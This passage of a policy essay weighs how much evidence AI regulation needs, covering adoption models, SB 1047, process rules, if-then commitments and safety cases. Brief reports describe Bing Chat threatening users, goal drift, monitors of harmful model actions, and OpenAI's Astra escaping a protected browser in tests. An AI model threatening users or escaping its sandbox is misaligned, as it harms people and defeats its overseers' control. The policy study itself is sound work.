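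Another set of invented figures shows the effect of this assumption alone. Full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 in each period. Without learning, society should not adopt AI at all, because the expected damage of 10.5 exceeds the benefit. The next table applies Gans's model to these figures and, for simplicity, gives both periods equal weight.

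| How people learn about the harm | Can society undo adoption? | Best adoption in the first period | Expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | Full | 6 |
| Only through use | No | About half | About 1 |
| In a laboratory, which finds a real harm half the time | Yes or no | None | 3 |

If people learn only through use and can withdraw the technology, society should adopt it at once. It expects to lose 0.5 in the first period, but it then knows whether to continue. The 65 per cent chance of a safe benefit of 10 is worth 6.5. If society cannot go back, full adoption would lose 1 on average, because a harmful technology would stay in place. It is better to adopt the technology in about half the economy, which gives an even chance of detecting the harm and exposes only that half to a permanent commitment. If a laboratory offers the same chance of detection,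 it is best to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore advise delay because, in their model, waiting produces evidence and adoption may be impossible to reverse. Gans advises faster adoption when evidence comes only from use, especially if society can reverse that adoption. But when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and may persuade a pessimistic one to allow some adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

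His argument has an important gap for the most severe risks. "Reversible" in his model means that society can stop using the technology, but people still suffer the damage done in the first period, as they did with thalidomide. If the technology could cause a pandemic in that period, widespread adoption would be a terrible way to learn about the risk. Gans mainly has other harms in mind, including lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Even for these, full adoption may not reveal the harm as quickly as he assumes, as the long history of asbestos suggests.

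#### Combining the two

Most AI systems probably produce both kinds of evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where expanding a technology is irreversible and its developer may gain more, or lose less, than society does. The paper recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the developer can expand the technology each period. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence is reassuring and holds it when the evidence is worrying. For example, the regulator might allow a company 10,000 users in the first three months and 100,000 in the next three if no serious harm appears.

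The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The developer may know more than the regulator, but under the cap it can use this knowledge only to go more slowly. If a developer that is more willing than society to take risks stays below the cap, it has either learned something worrying or wants to learn more first, and society benefits from the delay too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee.

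The proof assumes that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is never more cautious than society. A developer that holds back a harmless model for fear of bad publicity would violate the second assumption. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which would be very difficult once people can download the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

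### Unknown probabilities and losses that fall on others

All these calculations require estimates of the probability and size of the possible loss. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) explain that nobody can estimate the probability of global climate change from its frequency, as one can with a common illness, because such events are unique. The same is true of an AI catastrophe. In the worked example, a specialist who puts the risk at 10 per cent should favour waiting if a late rule would avert more than 10 per cent of the loss, while one who puts it at 30 per cent should favour waiting only if the rule would avert more than about 77 per cent. An ordinary disagreement between experts can therefore reverse the decision.

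In a decision under ignorance, we can still use the example to compare what happens if each choice is a mistake, as Collingridge proposed. If the government adopts the early rule with the refund and the risk is absent, the cost is 2.5. If it waits and the risk is real, the cost is 10 plus whatever part of *L* the late rule fails to avert, which has no obvious upper limit. This comparison favours the early rule without an estimate of *p*. But it assumes that the rule addresses the right danger, which the government may not be able to identify under ignorance.

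The calculations also assume that whoever decides bears all the costs. If the decision in the worked example belonged to a company that would pay the full 10 for the safeguard but suffer only a fifth of the loss, the company's expected loss from doing nothing would be 4, so it would not adopt the safeguard now. It would not adopt it later either, even if evidence proved the risk real, because a late safeguard that averted 30 per cent of the loss would save the company 6 and cost it 10. Better evidence would therefore not change the company's choice, and society would still face the expected loss of 20.

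Acemoglu and Lensman find a similar problem across the economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the new technology too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. Disinformation, for example, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the damage each firm is expected to do to others. But to set that tax, the government would need to know how much damage each sector might do, which is part of what it was waiting to find out.

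## How much evidence a rule should need, and rules that produce evidence

On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

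In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a California law might be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, while a large one would face strict duties even when people used it for basic tasks.

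Some of the bill's other opponents doubted the danger itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter to Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. He pointed out in a press release that the companies themselves acknowledge that the risks are real and growing quickly.

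Newsom and Lofgren asked for different evidence. An uplift study might convince Lofgren that a model helps novices make a pathogen, but Newsom could not use it to judge whether a threshold of computing power identifies the dangerous models.

### The case for a high standard of proof

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks, because significant legislation may otherwise do more harm than good. They do not define "highly committal", but a strong measure that is hard to reverse would presumably qualify. In the pathogen case, a ban on releasing the model would need strong evidence, much more than a duty to report the test results would.

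They want researchers to measure "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as a search engine. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, and 12 could with an AI model. The marginal risk is 2 in 1,000. A regulator who looked only at the 12 would overstate the model's effect, because 10 novices could have succeeded without it.

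A model's marginal risk depends on what the regulator compares it with. Suppose each new model helps one more novice in 1,000 succeed than the last. If the regulator always compares a new model with the previous one, the marginal risk will look tiny each time, even though ten more novices in 1,000 will succeed after ten releases. Comparing the latest model with a search engine would show the whole increase.

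Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses the same idea to defend a stricter standard. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argues that governments should keep to existing law until they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. He cites the support of leading experts, but he defines marginal risk more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues do, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. The two extra novices might not count under this definition, since governments already have laws against biological weapons. His firm's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* takes a similar position. It recommends enforcing existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law against people who misuse AI, and where existing law falls short, it would accept new laws that clearly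 define the marginal risk.

Casado supports his case with examples of false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet companies have since offered far more powerful models for years, and in his view the effects on security have been minimal. People also feared that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful example of this. These cases are a fair reason to be wary of alarm, but the safety of weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. Some of his examples of AI's good record, such as self-driving cars, are also narrow systems that can't give users laboratory instructions.

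### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Supporters of the precautionary principle, by contrast, would act before anyone has proved harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) arranges the principle's many versions from weak to strong. Under a weak version, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, a lack of decisive evidence is no excuse for refusing to regulate. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists placed it on whoever wants to carry out the activity, and did not limit the principle to serious or irreversible harm. Some environmentalists would forbid a risky activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur.

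Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, but a useful one when private groups demand unambiguous proof of harm before accepting any regulation. He rejects the stronger view that a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too.

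In the pathogen case, a government that permits the model may help a terrorist, one that bans it may delay a vaccine, and one that partly restricts it runs some of both risks. Because every option poses a possible risk to health, a strong precautionary principle forbids all three.

Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losses more than they value gains of the same size, so a new danger matters more to them than a cure they never had. They tend to think that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They also worry most about hazards that come easily to mind, which is why air crashes attract more concern than heat waves.

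A demand for proof can have a similar defect. Refusing any new rule until researchers understand the marginal risk treats inaction as the safe choice, although people remain exposed to the danger in the meantime. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how the philosopher Daniel Steel builds this point into the precautionary principle. His version requires decision rules that scientific uncertainty cannot paralyse and precautions that are proportionate to the threat. A rule that permits no regulation before the science is settled fails the first requirement, just as the strong precautionary principle fails Sunstein's.

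Sunstein briefly suggests a middle course of matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. This is compatible with a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy. But it works well only if weak evidence usually means a small risk, and Casper and colleagues think that for AI it often doesn't.

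### Why the evidence may understate the risks

Casper and colleagues do not dispute that evidence is indispensable. They argue that a policy based only on the evidence available now will neglect some risks systematically. Their case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies disclose selectively what they know about their systems.
2. Some harms are much harder to measure than others.
3. Unprecedented harms leave no record before they first occur.
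4. Much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from people with ties to them.
5. Other industries have demanded more proof in order to delay regulation.
6. Therefore a high standard of proof for every kind of rule will leave some real risks neglected, and will make evidence about them harder to obtain.

They illustrate selective disclosure with Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. It was usually helpful but sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but had no commercial reason to publish a report on the choices that had led to them, and did not do so. As a result, other developers could not learn much from the episode.

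Research on bias illustrates the problem of measurement. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but researchers have found that models trained this way still associate groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect and correct. A government that counted hostile statements might think the problem solved. Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. A study of harmlessness tests found that many of them mostly measured a model's general capabilities.

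Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example when discussing unprecedented harms. It flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights contributed to the engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But nine successes prove little, since a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights safely about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is similarly weak evidence about rare disasters, and weaker still because the models keep changing.

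Industry's influence on research is easy to document. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, in 2023. In one study, a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Casper and colleagues add that researchers' own values and backgrounds affect which problems they study. In a sample of 100 influential machine learning papers, values related to performance far outnumbered those related to users' rights or ethics. Researchers who think of fairness in terms of Western debates about race and gender may overlook caste in India.

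Some of these premises are stronger than others. Selective disclosure and industry ties give outsiders a reason to suspect that the evidence understates harm. The difficulty of measuring harm shows only that evidence is limited, and benefits are hard to measure too, as in Gans's example of AI tuition. Some companies may also gain by exaggerating danger, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound more capable to buyers. The evidence is probably biased, but nobody can say by how much, so a regulator cannot correct for the bias by adding a fixed amount to every estimate of risk.

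### How far the tobacco comparison carries

Casper and colleagues take their historical premise from Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, two historians who found the same tactics in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, industry interests promoted biased science and insisted in public that there was not yet enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who had helped organise such a campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later turned against it and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Industry's hold over research on leaded petrol had a similar effect.

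To show the resemblance, Casper and colleagues print three appeals for more evidence and ask readers to guess which one concerns AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Lofgren's 2024 letter, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The appeals are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because a person who rightly doubted a false alarm would have used much the same words. For example, anyone who urged the US government in 1976 to wait for better evidence before its mass vaccination against swine flu would have been correct, despite sounding like the tobacco industry.

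The tobacco and energy companies' demands for proof were dishonest because the companies already had the evidence or were keeping others from getting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the suppression of independent research on tobacco limited consumers' choice, and how the energy industry's internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. Some have also published alarming findings about their own models. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

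People can ask for more evidence in good faith. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to check the estimate against. Others can answer this argument about method.

A fairer test of good faith is whether people say what evidence would change their minds and support measures that would produce it. Bommasani and colleagues, the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024, do fairly well on this test. They proposed more transparency about advanced models, perhaps a public registry, and a system for reporting misuse. Casper and colleagues reply that most of these proposals give regulators no definite task, and that the four milestones at the end of the 2024 statement are too vague for anyone to know when researchers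 have reached them. The first milestone is a taxonomy of risks, which a large database of AI risks arguably provided before the statement appeared.

Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers held commercial positions that the statement did not disclose, including a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founder roles at several AI companies. The researchers later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers should have had this information because it affects how far they can trust the researchers' judgement, but it does not make the argument for a high standard wrong.

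Casado is open about his interest: he told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias", and that he hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. He does less well on the other part of the test, because his article asks for thorough research on marginal risk but does not propose requiring companies to supply the data for it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This gives little support to the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments. But the study does not cover private lobbying or companies'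 funding of the research that others cite.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues propose resolving the evidence dilemma by requiring different amounts of evidence for different kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

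"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that the opposite is true for process regulation. The less officials know about how dangerous models are, the more they can learn from a duty to test and report, so their ignorance is a reason to adopt the duty now. The argument assumes that a mistaken process rule does little harm and that somebody will use the information.

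SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. Developers' duty to send safety plans to the attorney general was mostly about process. The requirement that they be able to shut a model down was closer to substantive regulation, because it would have made some ways of running a model unlawful. Casper and colleagues propose only that developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure. A legislator who thought the evidence of danger was too weak to justify requiring a shutdown capability could still have voted to require this documentation.

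A process rule can also restrict what developers release. If a law requires an outside assessment before release and there are few qualified assessors, developers may have to wait months. A government can reduce this problem by allowing the assessment to finish after release, but it would then learn of some dangers too late.

### What the fifteen objectives would reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory objectives that they call "risk-agnostic" because none targets a particular danger. A government can therefore adopt them before it knows which danger matters most. The table groups the objectives by what officials would learn from each.

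| What officials would learn | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Which frontier systems exist, what they are for and how large they are | Registration of models; documents on intended uses and basic facts; records of computing resources |
| How dangerous a system appears in tests | Risk assessments by the developer; assessments by independent third parties |
| How the developer guards against harm | Plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; documents on shutdown procedures |
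| What happens once people use the system | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the developer's account is true and complete | Redacted documents for the public and full ones for the authorities; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |
| What the evidence means | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |

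In the pathogen case, an independent assessment would let the regulator check the company's test results. Incident reports and monitoring are more useful than assessments before release for finding harms that nobody has thought of, because assessors mostly test for dangers already on their list.

Nine of the 15 objectives only require developers to write things down. This matters because the law can give companies a reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about an engineer emailing his supervisor about a possible design flaw. The email may help someone who later sues the company. A company that records a danger may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked for it.

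A duty to document dangers would change this incentive, since a missing risk assessment would itself be a breach. If courts could also compare a developer's documents with its competitors', a company with unusually thin records would look careless. Casper and colleagues hope that developers would then compete to have the best safety practices. Developers might also have lawyers write bland reports that resemble everyone else's. That risk is a reason to combine the documents with outside assessments and whistleblower protection.

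### Seven jurisdictions in February 2025

Casper and colleagues checked how many of these objectives seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The next table counts their ratings.

| Jurisdiction | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
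| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one of the 15, a government institute for AI safety or security. These institutes could study models, but no law required developers to tell them much. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The ratings treat every objective as equally important. They also cover only what the rules provide for, so a high score does not mean a government was already receiving good evidence. Many of the EU's duties for general-purpose AI, for instance, had not yet begun to apply.

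### Partial agreement in 2025

Around the time of the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help California find a better approach. This led to the California report of June 2025, in which Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence can come from theory, simulations, attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with other industries, as well as observed harm. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode.

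The California report also describes how much the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and in May 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Lofgren would have found it harder to write her letter nine months later. But the new evidence still consisted of test results, which someone who insists on observed harm could dismiss. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but it recommends that the state learn more through public transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm.

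In July, all seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement published an article in the journal *Science* with three people who had worked on the California report. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, explained it in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). He said policy can help produce evidence faster, so that governments avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He suggested giving companies incentives to have outsiders test their models before release, and to publish the results and how much time and access the testers had. He also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. He acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation, which was Casper and colleagues' main historical complaint.

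By mid-2025 the two groups therefore agreed that governments should use rules to produce evidence. The seventeen had supported more transparency from the start, so they changed their emphasis more than their position. Counting the names also overstates how broad the agreement is, because largely the same people wrote the 2024 statement, the *Science* article and much of the California report.

The California report advises policymakers to centre their decisions on marginal risk, but Casper and colleagues warn that any forecast of it will be partly speculative. Neither group says how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a model's weights. They may also mean different things by evidence. Bommasani observes that health policy often relies on randomised trials, while economic policy accepts forecasts. A government that required randomised trials for AI might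 never restrict a model before release, since nobody could ethically run a trial to see whether terrorists succeed with the model's help.

### Evidence duties in recent laws

Legislators have since adopted several duties of this kind. Newsom signed California's SB 53, also by Wiener, one year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

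New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign its safety chapter, they agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, and to report serious incidents.

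These duties would give the regulator in the pathogen case the company's own account of its tests. California and New York rely heavily on publication, so journalists and academics can also look for weaknesses. The EU's code relies more on confidential reports, which can include details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish.

### Whether the duties are as cheap as their supporters claim

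Casper and colleagues think process rules place only a small burden on companies. They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to even the most demanding of their proposals, such as risk assessments. If a threshold makes a few companies register a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible compared with the risks of AI.

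This argument is reasonable for the largest developers but less so for others. Suppose an outside risk assessment costs £2 million. This adds 0.4 per cent to the costs of a company that spends £500 million on a model, but it adds 40 per cent for a university laboratory that spends £5 million, and may end the project. A government that wants cheap evidence therefore has to exempt small developers without exempting dangerous models.

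A report also takes more work to write when a court may read it, because lawyers will want to check every sentence. The engineers who answer their questions may be the same people who would otherwise be fixing the problem. A company that sells its model everywhere may have to describe it differently for California, New York and the EU, which is why the California report recommends that states align their standards. There is also some tension in Casper and colleagues' argument, because if companies already do most of this work, the duties add little to their workload but reveal less new information. The main benefit would then be that all developers have to report, including those with something to hide, and that outsiders can check and compare the reports.

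Companies may also fear that information gathered now will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that any such rules would come about because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from that information. This is convincing as long as the information is balanced. But most of the 15 objectives collect evidence of risks and harm, and none requires anyone to record benefits. A regulator who receives 200 incident reports a year, and nothing about the patients a model has helped, may think the model is more harmful than it is. Governments could correct this fairly cheaply by studying benefits as carefully as harms.

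### Evidence that nobody acts on

The more serious objection is that evidence may change nothing for a long time, as happened with asbestos. US officials must consider public comments before they issue a rule, but often do no more than that. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to cite some comments mainly to protect a decision against a legal challenge. This shows that a government can put evidence on file and carry on as before, though not that the agencies were wrong to reject the comments.

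One reason for inaction is that experts disagree about what the evidence means. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, combining it, and agreeing on it. Researchers produce a lot of evidence (they submitted more than 25,000 papers to NeurIPS in 2025), and the International AI Safety Report brings much of it together. But he knew of no established process for AI scientists to reach a consensus for policymakers, and he proposes that NeurIPS create one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel's authors discuss their disagreements repeatedly, and where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms.

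Such a process might stop companies and campaigners from each choosing their favourite study. It would also take time, which is a problem when developers replace their models every few months. The conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Even a firm consensus would not settle the political decision, because scientists can agree on how much a model helps a novice and still disagree about whether the benefits to medicine justify the risk.

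A reporting duty alone does not settle that decision either. If a law requires only disclosure, a developer could report that its model gives novices real help with a pathogen and lawfully publish the weights the same day.

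## Commitments triggered by test results

Unlike a reporting duty, an if-then commitment includes an obligation to act on test results. A developer or government promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, it will delay the model until specified safeguards are in place. The seventeen researchers who called for a high standard of evidence in 2024 also wanted a blueprint matching possible conditions to policy responses, which the newsletter Transformer noted was similar to if-then commitments.

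Karnofsky (2024) explains the idea in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He credits the name to another paper, but he helped develop the idea itself in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

A commitment triggered by test results addresses the evidence dilemma by letting people agree on a response while evidence is thin and carry out most of it only if a test gives a worrying result. If that happens, they don't have to start arguing about what to do. Someone who expects a dangerous ability to appear next year can make the same promise as someone who expects it never to appear, because the sceptic expects to do little more than run the tests.

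### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example concerns the same danger as the pathogen case. The table divides it into five parts.

| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Threat | A model replaces an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so many more people could make one |
| Capability threshold | With the model's advice, a malicious person without deep expertise has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
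| Test | Evaluations of how close the model is to that ability |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| Deadline | Before the developer deploys, or even stores, a model with the ability |

He suggests that a "substantial chance" might mean a chance of more than 10 per cent for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend.

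The ideal test would be an uplift study in which novices tried to make and release a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the model's part in a chat to find out where advice helps most, then build quick automated tests from the transcripts. Most tests in 2024 were simpler and asked models questions about biology or chemistry. This is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that fails is unlikely to be dangerous, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

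To meet the deadline, developers must start building safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10 per cent, the rate rises by 2 percentage points every three months as models improve, and the safeguards take nine months to build. The developer must then start work when the rate reaches 4 per cent. Karnofsky recommends such a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when a model is near the threshold. If the rate jumped from 4 to 12 per cent with the next model, the developer could keep its promise only by holding that model back.

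Karnofsky thinks these commitments suit sudden catastrophes that people can prevent. They are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, such as a writing assistant's effect on critical thinking. They also depend on someone having foreseen the danger, although a safeguard such as strong security for model weights may help against unforeseen ones.

### Addressing some risks and deferring others

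Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply related reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They plan for artificial general intelligence, which they illustrate with a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for harm and correct it. They reject this approach for harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. Manhattan Project scientists, for instance, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theory.

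Shah and colleagues accept that early precautions against severe harm may be mistaken, and cite the evidence dilemma as the reason. They therefore sort risks by whether foreseeable improvements in AI could produce the dangerous ability. If so, they say researchers should work on safeguards now. If not, researchers should defer the risk until they know more about how the ability would arise, because safeguards will then be much easier to design. DeepMind is working on safeguards against the misuse of models for cyberattacks, but is deferring the risks from systems that edit their own weights.

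Deferring action on a risk is safe only if some warning comes before the ability that creates it. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of increases in computing power, data and research effort. Their approach can tolerate surprises that are rare, moderate in size and limited to narrow skills. In one study they cite, researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks for models trained with ten times more computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Performance on single tasks is harder to predict, though it almost never jumps from chance to above 90 per cent in one step.

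This evidence is more reassuring about general progress than about a single dangerous skill. An error of 20 points would be twice the threshold in the weapons example. Shah and colleagues also concede that outsiders might find a way to get much more out of a model already in use, which would suddenly give its users abilities that nobody had tested.

Safety research must also keep pace with capabilities. The assumption about jumps concerns progress relative to computing power and effort, so progress could still be very fast in calendar time. Suppose researchers would normally have three years' warning of an ability and need two years to prepare. If AI systems take over much of AI research and capabilities advance three times as fast, the warning shrinks to one year, and safety research must go at least twice as fast to finish in time. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities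 research at roughly similar rates for now, since both involve tasks such as running experiments, but they find it hard to predict which will benefit more in the longer term.

Someone also has to notice when the reason for deferring a risk no longer holds. DeepMind deferred "goal drift", in which a model's aims change as it reasons after training, partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the spot. Shah and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of that weakness. By July 2026 a model had scored 97.5 per cent on the benchmark's first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The score is a good reason to reconsider the deferral, though it does not prove that models' goals drift.

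### The "cannot rule out" standard

A commitment that applied only once tests had proved an ability would seldom apply in time, because the tests prove so little. Some developers therefore apply safeguards unless they can rule the ability out, which puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe. For example, if a model passes the quick biology tests and no laboratory trial exists, the uncertainty is a reason to apply the safeguards.

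Anthropic used this standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had already moved in this direction in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Similarly, OpenAI began in December 2025 to plan as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's Bloomberg report *OpenAI* (2025).

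Shifting the burden of proof in this way resembles the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein's objection to them has less force here because the burden concerns one named ability, and failing to meet it leads to safeguards, not necessarily a ban. The safeguards still require resources. OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

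The standard does not specify how unlikely a dangerous ability must be to count as ruled out. Karnofsky expects that developers will probably never be able to rule one out completely. If they treated every remaining doubt as a reason for the strictest safeguards, the threshold would soon stop distinguishing between models.

Safety cases extend the standard to models that do have the ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A developer has to argue that the whole deployment is safe, including its safeguards and the people who will have access.

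The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the harm, but Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop working for the most capable models. When it does, a developer must argue instead that its safeguards prevent the harm. To support this, it can have a red team attack the safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work to make up for having less time than a determined criminal. If the red team fails, the developer learns how hard the harmful capability is to reach, but researchers cannot yet convert that difficulty into an overall level of risk.

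Other arguments address the risk that a model might cause harm without a malicious user. A developer can argue that it would notice and stop a harmful action, or that training gave the model the intended goals. In principle, the developer could also use the model's inner workings to show that the model produces only safe outputs, but Shah and colleagues think researchers are far from being able to do this.

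### Astra and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's response to its model GPT-6 Astra was a public test of the "cannot rule out" standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has defined capability levels since December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal.

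On 7 August 2026, after preliminary tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. In later tests, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named it the first Critical model. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release, but planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

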